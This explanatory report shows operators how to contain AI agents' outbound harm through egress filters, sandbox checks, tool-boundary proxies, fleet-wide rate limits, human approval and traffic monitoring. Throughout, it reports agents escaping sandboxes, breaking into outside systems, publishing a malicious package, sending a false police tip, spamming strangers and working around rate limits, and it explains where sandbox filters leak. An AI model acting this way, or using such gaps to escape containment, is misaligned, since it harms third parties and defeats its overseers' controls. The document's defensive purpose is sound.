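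Shared platforms weaken an allowlist further, because one domain can host content or services from many parties. The preset list in Codex's cloud version has 71 domains, including github.com, gitlab.com, google.com and azure.com. Docker points out that allowing github.com allows everything its users have put there. A rule for azure.com that covers subdomains also allows connections to virtual machines that Microsoft's customers run under names ending in azure.com. Path rules can narrow access on sites that give each customer a separate path, but someone has to write and maintain them, and they need a proxy that can read the path.

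A read-only rule also has gaps. By convention, a GET request changes nothing on the server, but websites don't have to follow that convention, and some confirm a subscription or delete an item when a visitor merely opens a link. Reading also uses server capacity, which matters when agents request one page as often as they requested Vanderbilt's. Reading can also be part of a break-in. Anthropic's research model got into one company's application partly by reading credentials from a debug page that the company had left exposed. A read-only rule alone would have allowed that request, but a destination rule would have blocked it because no one would have listed the company.

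### Misconfigured filters and how to test them

A network policy has no effect on traffic that bypasses the filter, and current products let some traffic do so. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code (an isolated environment with limited access to everything outside it) restricts only shell commands. Its list of allowed domains doesn't apply to the agent's own tool for fetching web pages or to local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. Similarly, GitHub's firewall covers processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not MCP servers or the steps that set up the environment. Operators can close this gap by running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine and filtering that machine's traffic.

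Defaults can be just as important. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If an operator turns it on but it can't start, for example because a software component is missing, the agent runs commands without a sandbox unless the operator has set it to quit instead. Codex starts with network access off, which is safer. But if an operator turns the network on without also turning on the separate filtering feature, the agent has unrestricted access, even if the settings file contains a list of domains.

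The three intrusions that Anthropic reported in July came from a mistake of this kind. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that internet access was open. Anthropic wrote in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It then checked transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various other sandbox misconfigurations, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Other organizations should expect the same problem, since it occurred repeatedly at one that specializes in these systems.

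In response, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They don't apply to customers who use its safeguarded models, but much of the advice would suit any operator:

- Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's API, and the keys for the API stay outside the sandbox.
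- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses, first by analyzing the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise closely, and the model should stop and report if it gets out. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for other ways to do it.
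- State the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt, as instructions and not as facts about the environment.

The last item addresses the false statement in earlier prompts that Claude had no internet access. That statement gave the models a reason to think real systems were part of the exercise. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains valid even if the network isolation has failed.

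Anthropic doesn't spell out how to verify the configuration. A reasonable check before a run would go as follows.

1. List everything that can open a connection, including web tools, MCP servers and setup scripts.
2. From inside the environment, using the agent's own tools, make one request that should succeed. If it fails, the rest of the test means little, because the network may simply be down.
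3. Make several requests that should fail. Try an unlisted name, a bare IP address, an unusual port and both versions of the internet protocol (IPv4 and IPv6). Aim them at a server that the operator controls.
4. Check that server's log. An error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out.
5. Turn the proxy off and confirm that connections now fail instead of going out directly.
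6. Cancel the run if any result is wrong, and repeat the check after every change to the environment.

In step 2, it is easy to run the tests outside the sandbox by mistake. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that commands they type themselves usually run outside it, so users have to ask Claude to run the test commands.

These connection tests would catch an open path like the one in Anthropic's incidents, but not the flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape their environment, because nobody knew about it. Organizations can try to find unknown flaws by having models attempt to escape, but a failed attempt is weak evidence of safety when the real evaluation will consist of thousands of attempts, perhaps by a stronger model. This is presumably why Anthropic recommends testing at length before starting the evaluation.

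Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April. If someone forgets a rule, the job breaks and its owner complains, whereas with open access by default the job would run normally and nobody would learn of the gap. However, the April effort did not prevent the July disclosures, because it had missed evaluations, especially those in partners' environments.

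### Judging operations instead of destinations

The ticket rule in the example policy depended on the ticket service using different web addresses for different kinds of request. Many services accept every kind of request at the same address and put the details in the request body, which a path rule doesn't check. An organization can instead enforce policy at the tool boundary, between the agent's software and the service. A program there translates each tool call into an operation, such as "create a ticket in project X with this text", and checks whether the agent is allowed to perform it.

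*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent never holds the password or key for a service. The agent sends each proposed call to a proxy, where a component called a connector identifies the action, the resource and the arguments. The proxy refuses calls by default. Rules written by the party responsible for the data can permit a call, and a second set of rules for the particular agent can only narrow what the first set permits. The proxy then denies the call, permits it, or holds it until someone outside the agent decides. It can also trim a permitted call, for instance by removing a field that the agent may not change, and can filter the reply before the agent reads it.

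The authors prove, under stated conditions, that rules for an agent can't widen the owner's limit. In simplified form:

what the agent can do ⊆ what the owner's rules permit ∩ what the credential permits

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∩ means the overlap of the two sets. If the credential allows edits to fifty projects and the owner's rules permit new tickets in two, the agent can create tickets in those two at most, and its own rules may limit it to one. In the example policy, the boundary could permit new tickets with the supplier, forbid changes to other people's tickets, and hold any ticket labeled as a security emergency until an employee has read it. That would give the operator a chance to catch the false bug report that every network filter let through.

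Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version with four models on 71 tasks, using imitations of the workplace services Jira and ServiceNow. The comparison group had six rules about handling data in the prompt but no boundary. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The full experiment had 3,621 trials. In its main comparison, agents with only the written rules failed 57.6% of the time, while agents with the boundary failed 0.2% of the time.

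The result is less direct evidence about outbound harm. The failures include leaks of the organization's own data as well as forbidden changes, so 0.2% is not the rate at which agents harmed anyone outside. The evaluation also left out the production system's controls on writing and its human approval process, which would protect third parties most. The authors work at Redpanda, which has its own production version of the system.

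The guarantee holds only if every relevant call passes through the boundary and the connector describes each call correctly. An agent with a shell and an open network connection could bypass the boundary and contact the service directly, so the operator still needs egress filtering. In one measurement of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write the description and keep it accurate. Relying on labels that the tools provide takes less work. Codex always asks for approval before a call to an app or MCP tool labeled destructive, but a tool with a missing label may not trigger that rule.

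Inside a company, the owner of a database can write the boundary's rules for it. The supplier in the example has no access to the operator's proxy, so the proxy enforces the supplier's limits only if the operator finds out what they are and adds them.

### An older filter that mainly helps other networks

Internet providers have been able to use a filter like this for more than 25 years. Every packet carries a source address, which the recipient uses to reply, and the sender can forge it. Attackers forge addresses to hide or to make other machines attack for them. To do the latter, they send small requests to many servers under the victim's address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The recipient of a packet can't easily detect a forged address, but the network where the packet starts can, because it knows which addresses it has given to its customers.

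Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, an internet standards document also known as RFC 2827 or BCP 38, reduced the remedy to two rules for the router that connects a customer:

- If the packet's source address is in the customer's range, forward it.
- If it is anything else, drop it.

The practice is called source-address validation. Ferguson and Senie acknowledged that it does nothing against floods from genuine addresses, and that a sender can still forge another address in the same range, but it makes attacks traceable at least to the right network. They also wrote that all network administrators must ensure that they "do not become the unwitting source of an attack", a duty that would suit operators of agents just as well.

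Many networks did not act on it. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) analyzed data from the Spoofer project, whose volunteers run a program that sends packets with forged addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the volunteer's network isn't filtering properly. At least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let forged packets out, and the share of networks that filtered had not measurably risen in a decade. The figure was about the same in November 2026, when CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, the project's running summary, showed that 202 of 777 networks tested over the past year (26%) let out forged packets from at least some of their addresses. That count covers IPv4 addresses, which are older and still common, and excludes tests from behind routers that rewrite addresses. Volunteers choose where to run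 the tests, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole internet, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

Luckie and colleagues blame the incentives, since a network that filters has to do the work but remains just as exposed to attacks from other networks. Appeals to good citizenship did little to change this. Among networks that had joined a voluntary program for routing security, 25% of those tested from behind an address-rewriting router could still send forged packets, compared with 22% of networks in general. The figure for members was lower, at 11%, in tests without such a router, but these were probably the tests they ran on themselves to join. The researchers also heard that FedRAMP's guidelines nearly included the filter, but cloud providers objected that it was "too hard to implement". This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with FedRAMP's current baselines,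 which don't include outbound protections.

Telling networks about the problem didn't help much either. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial with 2,320 operators that varied the wording and channel of the notifications. It found no significant overall improvement over operators who received nothing, though one Brazilian mailing-list group did do better. Earlier, after the Spoofer project began sending public emails to mailing lists of network operators, the share of faulty networks that fixed the problem had risen from 21% to 31% in Brazil and from 16% to 24% in the United States. The emails may have had little to do with that rise, since some networks in the trial's control group also fixed the problem.

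Lone and colleagues then surveyed the operators. Of the 32 who replied, 90% knew that their network lacked the filter. When asked why they hadn't installed it, 30% said they didn't know how, 30% lacked the time, and 18% feared downtime or slower service. The response rate was under 2%, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that ignorance of the problem was not the main obstacle.

Unlike source-address validation, an allowlist of destinations also benefits the operator by keeping its secrets from leaking. More specific rules, such as the ban on registering at PyPI or posting in other companies' projects, mostly protect outsiders. Unless incentives change, these rules are likely to spread as slowly as source-address validation did.

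Luckie and colleagues concluded that the most likely way to reach the remaining networks was for equipment makers to turn the filter on by default. That should be easier with agents, since a handful of companies write the software that many operators use. GitHub's firewall is already on by default, with a recommended allowlist. If a vendor also made agents' access to package registries read-only by default, operators would protect PyPI's users without having to think about them.

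Defaults would need checking too. Luckie and colleagues met network operators who believed they had deployed the filter everywhere but had never tested every part of their network, and equipment upgrades kept opening new gaps. No one can audit the filter from outside, so the project needs volunteers inside each network. Similarly, third parties cannot confirm that an operator has restricted its agents until an agent turns up on their site.

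### The cost in usefulness

An agent with a narrow job loses little from an allowlist once the list is right. OpenAI concedes that getting it right takes some trial and error, and mistakes are annoying. In *Codex with 'unrestricted internet access' are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that Codex refused every custom domain despite a setting that was supposed to allow them all. We can't tell from one complaint how common this is, but a frustrated user might understandably switch a filter off altogether.

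The best measurement comes from the tool-boundary experiment, in which the share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% with the boundary in place. But many of the tasks fulfilled without the boundary involved a violation. When Millstone and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent completed usefully and without exposing protected information, the boundary raised the rate by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). Whether an operator sees this as a gain depends on whether it minds the violations, and it may notice only the lost tasks if the victims are strangers.

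Coding agents can often do most of their work without live network access. Codex's cloud version installs the software a task needs while the network is open, then starts the agent offline. An operator can also keep its own copy of a package registry, so the agent never contacts the public one and has nowhere to publish. AISI's agents might have been able to get their tools that way.

Research and browsing agents are harder to restrict because no one can list in advance the sites they will need. Claude Code's sandbox asks the user for approval when a command needs a new domain. This works for a programmer who sees three requests a day, but someone whose agent consults two hundred sites will soon approve requests without checking them.

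An operator can have agents search stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. By default, Codex takes web search results from an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI does this to reduce exposure to hidden instructions, but it also protects websites, because an agent reading a stored copy can't overload a site or submit a form on it. The agent can't see recent content, pages behind a login, or anything else missing from the index.

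If the agent needs live pages, a sensible compromise is to let it read public sites but send data to only a few, by having the proxy allow GET and HEAD requests to any public site and POST requests only to listed ones. This rule would probably have blocked the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It would also block some legitimate reading, because many sites use POST for searches. It would not stop the agent from flooding a site with page requests or breaking into one using only GET requests, so the operator would also have to cap request volume and monitor the agent's activity.

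Connection rules do little to prevent harm from an agent whose job is to fill in forms or write to strangers, because its harmful messages go to the same places, by the same methods, as its useful ones.

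## Limiting how much and how fast agents can act

A rate limit applies to permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, so it can reduce harm from agents that send useful and harmful requests to the same places. It limits how many requests of either kind go out before someone notices a problem. Its effectiveness depends largely on what the operator counts. A separate cap on each agent is the simplest choice, but it gives outsiders little protection when an operator runs hundreds of agents.

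### The token bucket

A token bucket is a standard way to enforce a rate limit. The bucket starts with b tokens, which is also the most it can hold. Each action uses one token, and the system adds r tokens a second whenever there is room. When the bucket is empty, the next action waits or fails. In any period of T seconds, an agent can spend at most the b tokens that were there at the start and the rT tokens that arrive during the period:

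actions in time T ≤ b + rT

The burst size b lets an agent fetch a page and its images without waiting, and the refill rate r limits its average request rate over time. With b = 10 and r = 1 per second, one agent can make at most 10 + 3,600 = 3,610 requests in an hour, which most websites can handle.

Now suppose the operator gives a bucket like this to each of 1,200 agents, about the number that used OpenAI's message board in July, and they all send requests to the same site. Together they can send 1,200 × 3,610 = 4,332,000 requests in an hour, including 12,000 at the start, without any agent exceeding its cap. For comparison, when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his page on English Wikipedia got just over 2.8 million views in a day, according to The Signpost (2025). Wikipedia, one of the largest sites in the world, found that traffic high but manageable, but a small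 site would probably go down under the agents' requests.

### One cap for the whole fleet

To prevent this, the operator needs one bucket per destination, shared by its whole fleet. With the same settings, the fleet could then send a site up to 3,610 requests an hour, or about three per agent. The forward proxy is a good place for the bucket because it handles every agent's traffic and counts each request from a script separately. An operator with several proxies must make them share a count. Many small sites may share one server, so a second, looser cap for each IP address can be useful.

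An operator can pool requests only across its own agents. If a thousand companies each run one well-behaved agent and all of them choose the same site, that site is still flooded with requests. A model provider could pool the requests that go through its own web tools, but only the site can see the total number it receives.

Even a shared cap fails if it is far above what the site normally handles. DseWiki, the programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. TechSpot reports that the researchers' published dataset contains 14,666 agent edits under 3,103 names between May 11 and July 2, though some other counts are higher. The agents averaged about 277 edits a day, which is a decade's worth every two hours. But each name averaged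 fewer than five edits, which would all fit within a ten-token burst. A fleet-wide cap of one request a second wouldn't have helped either, because even in the busiest week the agents averaged only about one edit every 47 seconds.

Writing therefore needs a much lower cap than reading. If the fleet had shared a bucket for edits to DseWiki with b = 10 and r = 10 per day, at most 10 + 10 × 53 = 540 edits could have gone through in those 53 days. An alert on the first refused edit would have been more useful than the cap, since these agents weren't supposed to post anything. Both would have required the proxy to recognize which requests were edits.

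### What automated traffic does to public websites

Automated requests to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, have risen significantly since 2024. Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) calls the load unsustainable and announces limits across all Wikimedia APIs. Unauthenticated automated requests, which don't come from a logged-in account, made up about 33% of API requests at the end of 2025, according to MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026).

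In October 2026, Wikimedia disclosed that OpenAI's agents had visited millions of its pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers and programs search a free database of facts. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that the traffic was possibly tied to a partial outage of that service in May. The outage lasted just under four days. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's review, reports that half of outside requests timed out at the peak and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old. The review attributes the outage to "aggressive web scrapers" without naming OpenAI, so the agents' share of the damage is unknown.

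Wikimedia had trouble using its own limits to fix the problem. The query service already had a token-bucket rate limiter, but under load it also throttled the program that keeps the database current (Wikimedia, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad*, 2026). The data fell behind, which triggered further limits on Wikidata itself. Engineers then restricted the heaviest users they could find in a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects. The outage continued through the weekend because the sample had missed a scraper. On Monday they found the scraper in the query service's own logs and applied a rule against it, and timeouts returned to their usual level.

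A scraper that sends queries requiring a lot of computation can overload a database with too few requests to stand out in a general traffic sample, which may be what happened here. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) describes one response. Crossref, which runs a database of research publications, now sets different limits for different types of request. An operator can do the same in its own token bucket by deducting one token for a simple lookup and, say, twenty for a complex search.

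Wikimedia's emergency limits also restricted legitimate users, according to Novaknown, and the foundation later lifted them. During a separate outage in January, a hasty block shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour. A site under pressure often has little information about whom to block, but the agents' operator can slow the specific traffic causing trouble.

### Slowing down when a site asks

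Websites can tell automated visitors to slow down in a few ways. A site can add a crawl-delay line to robots.txt, its file of instructions for crawlers, to ask them to wait a certain number of seconds between requests. This line isn't part of the formal robots.txt standard, and some crawlers ignore it. A server can also refuse a request with status code 429 ("too many requests") and include a Retry-After header specifying how long to wait.

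These signals have the same problem when agents in a fleet follow them separately. A ten-second crawl delay should mean 360 requests an hour, but if 1,200 agents each wait ten seconds between their own requests, the site gets 432,000. An older Wikimedia access policy asks clients to wait for each request to finish before sending another. This works well for one client, because the client slows down when the server does, but 1,200 agents following the rule separately may still send the server 1,200 requests at once.

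The proxy should therefore apply the signals to the whole fleet:

- Use the crawl delay, if there is one, as the refill rate for that site's shared bucket.
- After a 429, stop all requests to the site until the Retry-After time has passed.
- If the site gives no time, wait a minute and double the wait after each further refusal. Spread out the restarts so that the agents don't all return in the same second.
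- After several refusals, end the task or ask a person to look at it.

It is risky to rely on agents to obey a site's rate limits. In the milder cases that Anthropic reported in October, Claude often responded to an obstacle by working around it, and an agent could treat a 429 ("Too Many Requests") response the same way. Crossref mentions heavy users who send large volumes of complex requests from multiple IP addresses. When an operator's agents spread their requests like this, deliberately or not, they make it harder for the site to enforce its limits.

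### Budgets for money and effort

A token bucket limits how fast an agent can send requests, but not how many it can send in total. At one request a second, an agent can send about 2.6 million requests in 30 days. The operator can also give each task a fixed budget that doesn't refill.

For purchases, the budget should cap the running total as well as each payment. If an agent needs approval only for orders above $100, it can place forty orders of $50 and spend $2,000 without approval. A daily limit of $200 would stop it after the fourth order. The limit mainly protects the operator's money, but it also saves suppliers from packing and canceling unwanted orders.

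A cap on model spending limits how many steps an agent can take. If each step costs two cents, a $10 budget ends the task after 500 steps. That would help against the persistence seen in several of the 2026 incidents. An eight-hour limit would have cut short every run behind Anthropic's intrusions, though perhaps after the break-in. But money is a poor measure of harm to outsiders, since one cheap step can trigger thousands of requests. The same budget also buys more steps when model prices fall, whereas caps on steps, hours and outgoing requests stay the same.

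### Slowing contact with strangers

In 2002, Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* proposed limiting how fast a computer can contact machines it hasn't contacted recently. An uninfected computer mostly returns to recent contacts, while a fast-spreading virus contacts as many different machines as it can.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a version that works as follows:

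1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines. Connections to those machines go through immediately.
2. When the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, and that machine replaces the oldest one on the list.
4. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection requests from the computer.

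Each second, the queue grows by the number of new machines the virus tries to contact, minus the one the throttle releases. At 20 attempts a second, a queue that holds 100 should fill in about 100 ÷ 19 = 5.3 seconds. In tests it took 5.44 seconds on average, and five connections got out. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real and much faster virus, in a quarter of a second, after one connection got out.

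Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 computers. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes on average. With throttles on half of the computers or fewer, it spread about as quickly as without them, though it generated less traffic. With throttles on three quarters, it infected about half of the computers in the same time and still hadn't reached them all after 70 minutes. When every computer had a throttle, it didn't spread. Early tests on ordinary office traffic in 2003 produced no false alarms, but a web page today can load content from dozens of servers, so a list of five would be too short.

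The throttle delays suspicious connections before it blocks anything, so a mistake usually delays a legitimate user by a second or two. Williamson later wrote that throttling can't stop a virus but can contain it until slower, more definite defenses are ready. For agents, the slower defense could be an employee who reads the queue.

The original settings would be too generous for agents. A program that contacts one new machine a second never builds up a queue, yet it can reach 86,400 machines in a day. At that pace, the Anthropic research model could have scanned its roughly 9,000 targets in two and a half hours. An agent that waits for each reply before trying the next machine may also never fill the queue, however strict the delay. The operator should also count new contacts over a whole day, including people and accounts as well as machines. The table gives illustrative, untested starting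 limits for a fleet with a fairly narrow job.

| New contact | What counts as familiar | Limit for the whole fleet | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that agents only read | Visited in the past month | 200 a day | Requests wait, and an employee gets an alert |
| Site that agents send data to | On the operator's list | 2 a day | An employee checks the site and the first submission |
| Email recipient | Has written to the operator or agreed to hear from it | 5 a day | Messages wait for an employee |
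| Account on an outside service | Opened by the operator's staff | 0 | An employee decides whether to open it |

The email limit would have reduced, but not prevented, the trouble caused by AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage gives agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 sent a long thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded with a furious public post. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the project's public records. The agent had written to two other well-known programmers in the previous half hour. According to the project's site, quoted in *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, the agents sent hundreds of such emails to programmers and educators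 before complaints made them stop.

Earlier in the autumn, four Claude agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, and most went to addresses the agents had made up. The project's timeline at AI Digest records that one campaign, to more than 50 charities, got no replies. Each agent sent only about five emails a day, fewer than many office workers send in a morning. A shared limit of five new recipients a day would have allowed at most 70 new recipients over the two weeks. But the note to Pike might still have gone out, because it was that agent's third of the day.

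After the complaints, the organizers changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. emailexpert reviewed the agents' activity and confirmed the change in *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, thought the emails had wasted very little time but admitted that people had reacted more negatively than the team predicted. Senders can easily underestimate how recipients will react when they don't have to read the messages themselves.

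Willison first thought it would be better to take away the agents' email accounts, but then realized that agents with unrestricted access to a computer could register for free webmail, so they would need the instruction anyway. An operator can combine the instruction with technical limits. Nylas (2026), whose software gives agents email accounts, lets operators write rules that reject a message to a blocked recipient before it is sent. To protect strangers, the operator instead needs a rule that rejects messages to everyone except known contacts, and a connection filter that keeps the agents away from other mail services.

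### Approval for acts that outsiders can't undo

Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI with one upload, and sending Philadelphia police a false tip took one form. A cap of one action a day would have allowed both. Agents should be blocked from acts like these until a person has approved the specific act.

The operator should decide which actions need approval by asking whether the people affected could easily undo the effects, not just whether the agent could reverse its own action. PyPI removed the package, but only after it had run on real systems. Anyone can revert a wiki edit, but reverting thousands of them took a volunteer's time. By this standard, agents should need approval to publish software, report someone to the authorities, delete other people's data or write to strangers.

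An agent's attempts to correct its mistakes can also create more work for outsiders. In May 2026 Willison criticized an experiment in which an agent placed orders with suppliers. When it made mistakes, it often sent the suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the orders. It also sent the police a diagram that they had to return for revision. Willison argued that people running such experiments should approve outbound actions that affect others.

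Approval takes time, so it makes sense to work out when it is worth the cost. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each report, at a cost of $2, and catches 80% of the false ones. If a false report costs its recipients $500 in wasted work, review pays for itself when

probability that the report is false × 0.8 × $500 > $2

which means when more than one report in 200 is false. For a report that could send police to someone's home, the cost of a mistake is far higher and review is worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

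The reviewer also needs enough information to catch a mistake. The text of the Philadelphia tip might have looked plausible on its own, so an approval request should show the exact message or file, its recipient, the task the agent was given and the evidence for any factual claims.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can handle 30 an hour. If 1,200 agents each propose one act an hour that needs approval, the operator needs 40 reviewers. With fewer, the reviewers will be tempted to approve requests without reading them, so the operator should limit these acts to the number its reviewers can read each hour, even if agents have to wait.

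## Detecting harm in network traffic

Even with caps and approvals, agents do far more than an operator's staff can review. Network logs can help staff decide which agents to examine first. The logs are much smaller than transcripts and include the thousands of requests that a script may send after a single tool call.

### What the logs contain

A flow record summarizes a connection by listing the two addresses, the ports, the times, and the number of bytes sent each way. It leaves out the content, so an operator can use it even when the traffic is encrypted. Flow records can show that an agent contacted 300 machines in an hour, or sent two gigabytes to an address it had never used.

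Domain lookup logs record the names of the sites a computer looks up. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, describes how Sysmon, a logging tool, can also record which program made each lookup. An operator could then set an alarm for any program that starts a shell after looking up a model provider's address. This logging misses agents that run in the cloud, virtual machines, or containers.

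Proxy logs have the most detail. In the CNCF test setup, the operator could use them to match a user's instruction to the outside calls that followed. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also log the path, the method and the site's response.

Failed connections and first contacts with new destinations are especially useful signs of outbound harm. Many failures suggest that an agent is guessing addresses. A new destination is more suspicious if many agents start using it at once. *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (2026) summarizes traffic in a matrix that shows how much each source sent to each destination, and tests this method on simulated agents. In a matrix of OpenAI's traffic, DseWiki might have stood out as an obscure site with small amounts of traffic from very many agents.

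Operators need to compare an agent's traffic with that of other agents, not people. In *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026), a personal assistant agent sent about 176,000 bytes per turn and received 354,000. When people browse the web, the data they send is usually a much smaller share of their total traffic, so an alarm designed for office workers might flag this agent's normal traffic as data theft.

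### Methods that internet providers use

RFC 6561, by Livingood and colleagues, lists nine methods for dealing with infected machines, most of which are ways to find the machines. It notes that the methods may also suit company networks. The last column of the table adapts each method to agents.

| Method | How an internet provider uses it | How an agent operator could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning customers' machines | Looks for weaknesses or signs of infection | Inspect its own machines directly instead |
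| Feeds of abuse reports | Receives lists of its addresses that others suspect | Subscribe for the addresses its agents use |
| Flow records | Looks for contact with botnets' control servers, or for machines joining a flood | Look for unfamiliar destinations and for agents converging on one site |
| Domain lookups | Compares them with lists of malware domains | Compare them with the domains the task needs |
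| Complaints | Reads mail to its abuse contact | Do the same |
| Reports to other networks | Tells them about infected machines it has noticed there | Tell a partner about agents misbehaving on the partner's network |
| Sinkholes and honeynets | Identifies infected machines that connect to decoys | Place decoys where agents have no reason to go |
| Pooled statistics | Contributes infection counts to an industry association | Share incident counts with other operators |
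| Intrusion detection system | Examines a quarantined machine's traffic to identify the malware | Compare agents' requests with known attack patterns |

Livingood and colleagues recommend against network scans because they can crash services, alter data or look like an attack, and because home routers often block them.

Decoys seem more promising for agents. They include sinkholes, which are servers that receive traffic meant for a botnet, and honeynets, which are networks of decoy machines. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy, so a single connection can justify an alarm. When OpenAI's agents probed the company's research network in June, staff dismissed the alert. An alert from a decoy might have been harder to dismiss. But a decoy on the operator's network can't detect an agent that goes straight to an outside website.

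According to Livingood and colleagues, combining several signals has worked well in practice and helps avoid false alarms, but a bot can do damage while the internet provider waits for confirmation. They advise providers that are in doubt to tell the customer about the infection. An agent's operator can usually act on weaker evidence, since pausing an agent is less disruptive than cutting off a household's internet.

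### The threshold random walk

Attackers often scan a network by trying many addresses to find machines they can attack. The simplest way to detect a scan is to count the addresses each source contacts. The intrusion detection system Snort used to raise an alarm by default when one source contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. An attacker could avoid the alarm by scanning more slowly, and a web crawler could cause a false alarm.

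*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a method that identifies scanners by their failed connections rather than by how quickly they make attempts. Scanners have to guess which addresses have a working server, while normal visitors usually know. The method considers only a source's first attempt to reach each address.

Suppose that 80% of a normal host's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. The method keeps track of a likelihood ratio:

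ratio = probability of these outcomes from a scanner ÷ probability of these outcomes from a normal host

The ratio starts at 1. If the outcomes are independent, each attempt multiplies it by a fixed number:

- A failure multiplies it by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.
- A success multiplies it by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4.

The operator then chooses how often the method should catch scanners, say 99% of the time, and how often it may accuse normal hosts, say 1% of the time. These choices set two bounds:

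- Raise an alarm if the ratio reaches 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99.
- Classify the host as normal if the ratio falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 1/99.

Four failures in a row take the ratio to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, which raises an alarm. If the third attempt succeeds and the others fail, the ratio goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the sixth attempt raises the alarm. With these numbers, the alarm comes when failures outnumber successes by four. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio takes equal steps up and down until it crosses a threshold, which is why the method is called threshold random walk.

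The upper bound limits false alarms because a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a normal host to produce any given sequence of outcomes that reaches it. Adding the probabilities of all such sequences gives the same minimum ratio for the overall chance of an alarm. A scanner's chance can't exceed 1, so a normal host's can't exceed 1/99, or about 1%. This holds only if the assumed success rates are right and the outcomes are independent.

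Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of recorded traffic from each of two research laboratories. The table compares the method's results at the larger one, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with those of two other detection systems, Snort and Bro. It excludes traffic that the researchers had already attributed to worms.

| Method | Scanners caught | Alarms that were correct | Average addresses contacted before the alarm |
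|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

The share of scanners caught is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had no independent list of scanners. They also counted hosts whose connection attempts mostly failed, which is the same behavior the method detects, and they admit this argument is "nearly circular". The method's speed is better established, because it caught all 122 scanners that Bro had already flagged at the laboratory, after they had tried four addresses on average.

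### Applying the test to agents

The original test monitors outsiders connecting to a network, but an agent operator needs to monitor its own machines. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Jung, Schechter and Berger, 2004) describes a related test that does this to find infected computers.

The test should quickly catch an agent that tries addresses at random. If most of the roughly 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned had failed to answer, the test would probably have raised an alarm within the first ten. But if an agent picks its targets from a list of live websites, nearly all its connections succeed, and the test classifies it as normal after four successes. The original version then stops checking that source, so an operator would need to restart the test each time. Even with restarts, an agent whose connections mostly succeed would rarely cause an alarm.

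*On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) describes a version that tests how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. This test could catch a fast scan of live sites, but it might also flag a busy research agent.

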